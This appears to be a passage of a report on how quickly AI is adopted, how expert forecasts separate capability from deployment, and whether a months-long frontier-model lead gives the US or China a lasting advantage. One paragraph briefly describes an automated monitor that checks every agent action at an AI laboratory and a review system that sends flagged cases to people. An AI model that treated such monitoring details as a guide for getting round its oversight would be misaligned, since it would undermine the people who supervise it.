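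Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Skill and access probably explain part of the difference between these firms and AI laboratories, but so does the work itself, since programming is one of the things AI does best. Price also matters, because OpenAI runs its own models and doesn't pay the retail price. At $600 a day, another employer would pay about $150,000 a year for each employee, which is more than many office workers earn.

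AI laboratories have also had to make complementary investments. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once in August, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. Mint reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in a month, or over 21,000. A separate system reviewed the agents' work afterward and sent about 50 cases a week to people. A company that wanted to use agents on this scale would have to build or buy similar systems, and its managers would need to know how to handle the cases sent to people.

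The laboratories' experience suggests that adoption lags can shrink from years to months when users have the skills, the data and a strong reason to change. It is much weaker evidence that output will rise as quickly as use. Laboratories may not be the fastest at turning AI into results, however, because their work includes expensive experiments and questions nobody has answered before. A bookkeeping firm has neither problem, so once AI can reliably do most of its work, the firm might gain more from a given amount of automation than Anthropic does.

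## Expert forecasts of the gap between capability and use

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. They gave the same odds that machines could do every occupation by 2116. Most of this 69-year gap probably comes from how the survey asked its questions, rather than from a delay that experts expect before people put capable AI to use. Forecasts of how much people will use AI, and of how the economy would respond to very capable AI, are better evidence about that delay.

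### The AI Impacts surveys

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts ran the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The two dates are now earlier, at 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

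The table shows when the combined forecasts reach 50% in each round. The date for occupations in the 2016 round comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put it 122 years away.

| Survey round | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
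| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them to do it. Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as requiring economic deployment, but the survey's definition does not require it.

An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expected people to have such machines and leave them unused for generations. He noted that the researchers who ran the survey were puzzled too, and Portfolio reports that they still cannot fully explain the gap.

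AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so the conflicting answers do not show that any individual was inconsistent. The people asked about occupations had first considered four particular occupations, which may have made them think of practical difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind.

Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. A survey can ask how likely something is to happen within 10 or 40 years, or how many years it will take to reach a 10% or 50% chance of having happened. The 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used both versions. Sarma and colleagues say that such framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

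The distant dates also depend on statistical choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives only three combinations of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each set of answers and combine the curves. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance within 20 years and a 25% chance within 50, the date at which the chance reaches 50% depends on the shape of the curve. In the 2023 round, the dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart on the two questions, 2027 and 2037.

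Forecasts of when AI could automate *every* task or occupation depend on the hardest ones. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey in which the median respondent gave even odds that AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do within 25 years, and 99% within 50. Most of the economic effect could arrive well before AI can automate the further 9%.

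AI Impacts considers its two questions conceptually similar. It called its own headline date of 2059 biased in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) because that date left out the answers about occupations. The two dates are therefore better understood as inconsistent estimates of when AI will be capable enough than as the start and end of its adoption. They are limited even as estimates of capability, because only about 10% of the researchers invited to the latest round responded, and the round probably underrepresents researchers at leading AI companies, who now publish less.

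### How much work experts expect AI to assist

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Portfolio reports that the panel's experts expect generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours by 2030. The median member of the public expects 10%.

Bick and colleagues' survey put the share at 6.3% in the spring of 2026. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year as it has since late 2024, it will reach 17% to 20% in 2030. If it instead keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach 11% or 12%. The experts therefore seem to expect recent exponential growth to continue, while the public seems to expect slightly less than linear growth.

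The experts expect more than four fifths of work hours to still not involve AI in 2030. This is a fairly direct prediction that diffusion will be slow when measured by intensity of use. But the forecast could understate AI's effect because it may leave out work that agents do alone.

The experts expect this even though they do not think AI will stagnate. *Introducing LEAP* reports that they gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a 28% chance of "slow" progress, and about a 50% chance of something in between. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that this summary misreported the answers, so these figures are less reliable than the forecast of work hours.

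### What economists expect if AI surpasses people

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated beliefs about capability from beliefs about its effects. They described three levels that AI might reach by 2030, then asked respondents how likely each was and what would happen to the American economy in each case:

- In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
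- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that would take five days.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or even days.

Respondents to the survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

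Economists put the probability of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61.4% on average, which Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* breaks down into 47% for moderate and 14% for rapid. Yet their median forecast for annual economic growth was only 2.5%, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Superforecasters, policy researchers, the public and employees of AI companies gave the same median forecast. This is most surprising for the AI company employees, since they have the most reason to expect a large effect.

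The economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050 even if the rapid scenario came true, so their low forecast is not mainly due to doubts about rapid progress. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. That scenario assumes that AI is *doing* almost half of today's cognitive work by then, while Karger and colleagues' scenario specifies only what AI *could* do. Much of the difference between 3.5% and 15% may therefore come from different assumptions about diffusion.

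Karger and colleagues counted an ability as achieved only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents who followed the instructions could therefore have expected low growth because of slow adoption, bottleneck tasks or restrictive policies, but not because of AI's mistakes or price. The growth forecasts do not distinguish among the first three reasons.

The employment forecasts indicate timing better. About 62% of American adults are in the labor force. In the rapid scenario, economists expected this to fall to 59.3% by 2030, according to Futurism, and to 55% by 2050. About 60% of the decline would therefore come after 2030, when AI in this scenario would already have surpassed people at most tasks. Economists attributed roughly half of the total decline, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

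The survey may have encouraged respondents to expect delays, because it instructed them to consider that regulation, social norms and integration problems could hold back use. Respondents also justified their forecasts partly by pointing to adoption lags and to how earlier general-purpose technologies had affected the economy. To that extent, their forecasts apply the slow-diffusion model and provide little support for it beyond the historical cases it is already based on, such as electricity and computers.

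### Whether the dispute is about capability or its effects

Respondents gave a probability for each scenario and an economic forecast for it, so Karger and colleagues could estimate how much each contributed to disagreement among experts. They found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from equally capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how quickly AI would improve. Although the groups' medians matched, forecasts varied more within each group than between groups.

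Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *The AI expectations gap*, which compared American workers with employees of Anthropic, where the research took place. The two groups differed far more about what AI would be capable of than about how that capability would affect jobs. Only 5% of American workers thought that AI would be capable of 80% or more of their present job by 2030, compared with over half of Anthropic's staff. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was very similar.

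The two findings are compatible. Sacher and colleagues compared groups with very different jobs and experience of AI, whereas Karger and colleagues mostly measured differences among experts. A programmer at Anthropic may also be right that AI will soon do most of her work, but that would be weak evidence about a nurse's work.

Some people who expect extreme progress in AI still expect a delay before it is widely used. NDTV's *All Humans Will Become Unemployable* reports that Tao Lin, an Anthropic researcher, thinks AI could match or surpass the best human experts in almost every field within 15 months. He also expects a considerable gap before mass unemployment, partly because there are not yet enough robots. This is his personal view, not Anthropic's forecast. Lin and a typical economist would disagree mainly about how long the delay will last.

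### The AI Futures Project

In *AI 2027*, slow adoption is largely not an obstacle to AI progress. The leading company uses its best agents for its own research before it sells cheaper versions, so AI can keep improving while most firms carry on as before. Once AI is far more capable than people, adoption becomes fast because AI plans and directs the construction of robot factories, and governments remove legal barriers by creating special economic zones.

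The scenario's early predictions about ordinary use have been fairly accurate. In the scenario, the agents of 2025 are unreliable but useful enough for many companies to fit them into their work, and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. The software company that He and colleagues studied was paying that much per developer by April 2026. Another prediction was turmoil in the job market for junior programmers in late 2026. American payroll data show that young workers' position has worsened in occupations exposed to AI, although nobody has established that AI is the cause.

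These predictions were fairly easy, however, and someone who believed in slow diffusion could have made them too. *AI 2027* differs from its critics' view in its claims about deployment in 2027 and later, and its early successes are weak evidence for those claims.

The project's forecasters are also much less certain than a single story with specific dates suggests. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo put a 10% chance on artificial superintelligence arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance on it arriving after 2195. His colleague Eli Lifland's corresponding years were 2028 and 2165. These ranges cover only when the technology will exist, not when it will be widely used. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also considers it plausible that progress before 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

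### How past forecasts have done

Experts have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems on a programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one set of these problems soon after the survey closed. The institute had found similar underestimates in earlier research.

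The AI Impacts surveys suggest that researchers were surprised too. The date by which they expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 17 years closer between the 2022 and 2024 rounds. This doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was wrong, since the new one could be wrong instead.

Forecasts about paid work may have erred in the other direction. In 2018, respondents to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey thought AI could already automate 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do, and would be able to automate 40% within five years. Nobody has measured that share, but in late 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of the freelance projects in Mazeika and colleagues' test. A project can fail because of a single task, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but 40% by 2023 looks too high.

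Famous predictions about replacing workers, such as drivers and radiologists, have also tended to be too early. These are a biased sample, because people remember confident predictions that failed. They are also poor evidence about adoption, since driverless cars were delayed mostly because the technology wasn't ready.

Experts may therefore underestimate how fast test scores will rise, while technologists overestimate how fast AI will replace workers. But the two kinds of forecast come from different people, and the technologists often had products to promote. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no set of resolved forecasts for checking how well its methods work.

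A fairer comparison would use the same people's forecasts of both capability and use. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has forecast both. Its experts underestimated how well AI would do on programming tests, and they predicted that AI will assist 18% of work hours by 2030. To be on course for that figure, the share would have to reach about 8% by the spring of 2027.

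## Strategic analysis of whether holding the best model is decisive

If AI assists only 18% of American work hours in 2030, as those experts expect, a country could hold the best model for months without its economy changing much. Yet some people think the first country to build artificial general intelligence will gain a lasting, perhaps permanent, advantage. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, calls them "sprinters" and counts Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk among them. They expect an early lead to bring enormous, self-reinforcing productivity gains.

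For the best model to be decisive, three conditions have to hold:

- The country that holds it can put it to use quickly.
- Rivals cannot soon match or copy it.
- The early gain becomes lasting power.

How quickly a country must put the best model to use depends on how soon its rivals will catch up. A country with a four-month lead would have to move much faster than one with a thirty-year lead.

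### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose two countries each take ten years to put a new model to full use, at an even pace, and one gets the model four months before the other. The most the leader can ever be ahead, as a share of the model's full effect, is

lead ÷ time to full use = 4 months ÷ 120 months ≈ 3%

If full use takes only four months, the leader has the entire effect before its rival starts.

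| Time to full use | Leader's largest advantage | How long the leader stays ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3% of the full effect | 10 years and 4 months |
| 2 years | 17% | 2 years and 4 months |
| 4 months | 100% | 8 months |

In every row, the leader's total advantage over time equals four months of the full effect. Faster use only concentrates it in a shorter period. If the full effect doubled a country's output, the leader would gain a third of a year's output in total. If its buildings and machines were worth three years of output, investing the whole gain would enlarge them by about a ninth, which is valuable but far from permanent dominance. Quick use would be decisive only if the leader could do something in those months that its rival could not later match.

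The rival might also adopt faster. If it started four months late but needed eight years instead of ten, it would overtake the leader after 20 months.

A self-reinforcing lead would change the result. Suppose the leader's AI speeds up AI research enough to make ten years' progress in one, as Aschenbrenner thought possible for algorithms. A rival continuing at the old pace would take 124 months to reach the level the leader reached in 12, so the lead would grow from 4 months to 112. Even if full use still took ten years, the leader would at some point be ahead by 93% of the full effect.

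But if the rival's AI began to speed up research equally four months later, the rival would stay four months behind, and the largest advantage would still be 3%. The leader would have much better AI during those four months, since it would be making over three years of ordinary progress. The sprinters' argument therefore depends heavily on rivals being unable to start the same process soon afterward. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates also suggest that the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

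### How far rivals trail

Open-weight models provide the best public evidence of how long a lead lasts, because once these models catch up, rivals everywhere can use them. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the frontier on average between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and found the last date on which no model was significantly better.

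This test was generous to open-weight models, because it counted one as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of randomly resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI required a higher score instead, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI thinks it may have understated the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading laboratories do not always release their best models.

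Government tests point to a similar lag. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that it trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, and that the lag was greater on longer tasks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the frontier on cybersecurity.

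The strongest open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, so America's lead over China is probably also measured in months. The gap between open and closed models is an inexact measure of that lead, because Chinese companies keep some models closed. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin estimates the lead at only two to three months.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) explains why leads have been so short. Google published the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic says three Chinese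 companies did this with its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges.

Catching up may not stay this easy. Some people expect it to become slower and more expensive, which would give whoever came first a lasting advantage, as Sullivan and Feldman (2026) note in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

Computing power is already much harder to copy than a model. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, reports in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10%. If AI worked as a drop-in remote worker and each country's firms used their computing power at home, America could run about seven times as many copies as China, even if China's model were equally good. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in advanced chipmaking equipment have lasted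 for decades, because they rest on factories, capital and unwritten know-how. Such a lead is a better candidate for a lasting advantage than any particular model, but it also depends on electricity, and Graylin says China adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined.

### How restricted access changes the value of a lead

When a developer sells its best model worldwide, its home country gains little beyond the developer's revenue. A company in Brazil can start using an American model on the same day as a company in Ohio, so American firms get no head start.

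In 2026 developers reserved some of their strongest capabilities for selected users. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually skilled in cybersecurity. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra.

Holding the best model matters more when its developer restricts access to it. The selected users get a head start that others cannot buy, and rivals cannot easily distill a model they cannot query. The developer can also use the model in its own research before anyone outside sees it. If it does this for three months, and open-weight models catch up four months after the release, it has had a seven-month lead, although published estimates would show only four.

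However, restricting access also keeps the model from most of the country's own firms. A hospital in Ohio without access gains no more from it than one in Brazil. Holding the best model then matters more to the developer and its chosen partners, but the national economy gains less from it.

Graylin doubts that restriction achieves much. He cites reports that unauthorized people gained access to Mythos, and tests in which GPT-5.5, a publicly available model, matched Mythos at cybersecurity. Restricting a model does little to preserve a company's lead if a competitor sells a similar one. Restriction would be more effective if every leading developer held back at once, or if a government required them to.

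### Several races and the strengths of a society

Kahl and Jim Mitre of RAND had already argued that a country could come first in the contest for artificial general intelligence and still lose overall. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they describe five races between the United States and China: one to innovate, one to bring AI into national security organizations, one to bring it into the economy, one to supply the world's AI infrastructure, and a "race to the bottom" on safety that both countries should avoid.

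Kahl and Mitre think the United States has a narrow lead in innovation and a much weaker position in the other areas of competition. American companies are strong in software, but China installs more industrial robots and has factories that run around the clock without human workers. Kahl and Mitre propose tax credits and grants for AI in manufacturing, along with large retraining programs. They still think the frontier matters, and they also want strict export controls on chips and better security at AI laboratories.

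Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) heard similar views when they interviewed senior national security experts for *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI. The experts often called adoption the decisive factor. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips, enough to produce in a single day several times as much text as all the books ever written. They accept that this output has not yet changed the foundations of national power, and suggest that AI may not be capable enough or that people have not found the right ways to use it.

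The political scientist Michael Mazarr goes further, arguing in RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026) that success in the AI era depends mainly on a society's strengths. In a RAND podcast (2026), he uses the industrial revolution as an example. Like Ding, he notes that France was also inventive, but he attributes Britain's success to its private capital as well as its engineers. Britain then spent 50 to 75 years on reforms, such as limits on child labor, that helped society cope with the changes.

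In his research, Mazarr identified seven qualities of successful countries, including national ambition, opportunities for people of all backgrounds, and a willingness to learn and adapt. AI could strengthen or weaken these qualities. In China, DeepSeek's success encouraged national pride. But people who let AI do their thinking, or who expect it to take their jobs, may lose ambition. He recommends spreading AI skills through the whole population and reforming institutions as they adopt AI, and he thinks local governments, charities and companies will have to do most of this.

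Mazarr's theory is difficult to test, because he admits that people mostly recognize a learning and adapting society when they see one. Wei and Solingen raised a similar objection to Ding's historical theory. Mazarr also asks which countries prosper 50 years after a technology arrives, whereas the sprinters worry about the first few years. His examples cannot rule out a large early advantage, but they suggest that such advantages fade if other countries have the same technology and use it better.

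AI that could reorganize firms by itself would reduce the need for some of these strengths, such as a large supply of engineers. But countries would still have to decide who pays for retraining and how to treat people who lose their jobs. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise lists the labor market, public finances and social readiness among the factors that will determine which economies gain most. Mazarr thinks governments will have much less time for reform than Britain had, so a sudden transition could make a society's ability to cope more important.

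### American frontier capability and Chinese adoption

The United States relies more on frontier capability, and China more on wide adoption. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for "dominance" in a global race, and the government has limited the chips China can buy and removed rules that might slow developers. Webster quotes an analyst who says Chinese policymakers care far more about near-term use than about artificial general intelligence.

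Graylin compares this to the stag hunt, a game theory problem in which two hunters can catch a stag only by cooperating, while either can catch a hare alone. He thinks America is chasing the stag by itself while China collects hares. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because America does not need China's help to build a better model. He could still be right that America has chosen the riskier goal.

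His evidence for China's progress includes more than 100 million daily users of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, and 54% of the world's industrial robot installations. Recent Chinese models also cost about a tenth as much to use as American ones. But user and download counts are weak measures of how intensively people use AI, and factories can install robots without using advanced AI. Ding's evidence on cloud computing suggests weaker adoption in China. Nobody has published comparable figures for the share of work that AI does in each country, so it is unclear which is ahead in adoption.

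The two strategies also overlap. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said America would be winning if 80% of the world used American technology. His goal was to spread AI rather than to have the best model. In China, Graylin attributes the flood of open-weight models mainly to companies competing for customers, not to a national plan. Webster adds that China appears uninterested in artificial general intelligence, but that DeepSeek is an exception and the government may be pursuing it in secret.

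Kahl expects neither America nor China to win outright. America could keep its lead in the most advanced AI services while China spreads cheaper technology abroad and builds AI into factories and machines. Webster recommends that America prepare for a long contest for now but stay ready to sprint. Betting everything on artificial general intelligence would mean giving up other long-term investments, and if the breakthrough did not come, China could meanwhile strengthen its position in industry.

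### Whether an early gain would last

A lead in AI might become lasting power if other countries came to depend on the leader's technology. If a government built its tax and health systems around American models and data centers, switching to Chinese ones could be expensive. Arbel and Tokson doubt this dependence would be strong, because users treat models as largely interchangeable and AI products do not become much more valuable as more people use them. Graylin points out that the most popular model in the code editor Cursor changed almost every month in 2025, and that Cursor later built its own model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

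The monthly changes in first place are good evidence that no company has a secure lead, but weaker evidence that no country does. If the lead passes from OpenAI to Google to Anthropic, America remains ahead. Cursor's use of a Chinese model is more relevant, since it shows that an American company switched to a foreign model when that suited it.

Self-improving AI is the other main route to lasting power. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow self-improvement. They conclude that rivals would soon catch up once their own AI began to improve itself, unless the returns were exponential. Even with exponential returns, the leader would have to keep the method secret or have so much more computing power that rivals could not use the method equally well.

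A large economic lead would also have limits as a source of power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that such a lead would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to resist regulation since at least 2018, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is a reason to examine their claims carefully, but it does not make them false. Webster notes that some national security experts also accept the sprinters' view because of their own technical assessments.

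The most direct evidence is on whether rivals can soon catch up. For released models they mostly can, since leads last months. Computing power gives America a longer lead, however, and outsiders cannot measure the leads of unreleased models. There is some evidence of quick use at AI laboratories and at companies such as Klarna, but none across a whole economy. Quick use on that scale would probably require agents that could arrange their own adoption, and nobody has built such agents. The case for lasting power depends even more on future systems, because neither self-sustaining improvement nor strong dependence on one country's models has yet appeared.

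However, the conditions are not independent. An AI system capable enough to reorganize thousands of firms might also be capable enough to speed up its developer's research, so quick use and a self-reinforcing lead could occur together. A rival that obtained the same system a few months later would be able to use it just as quickly.
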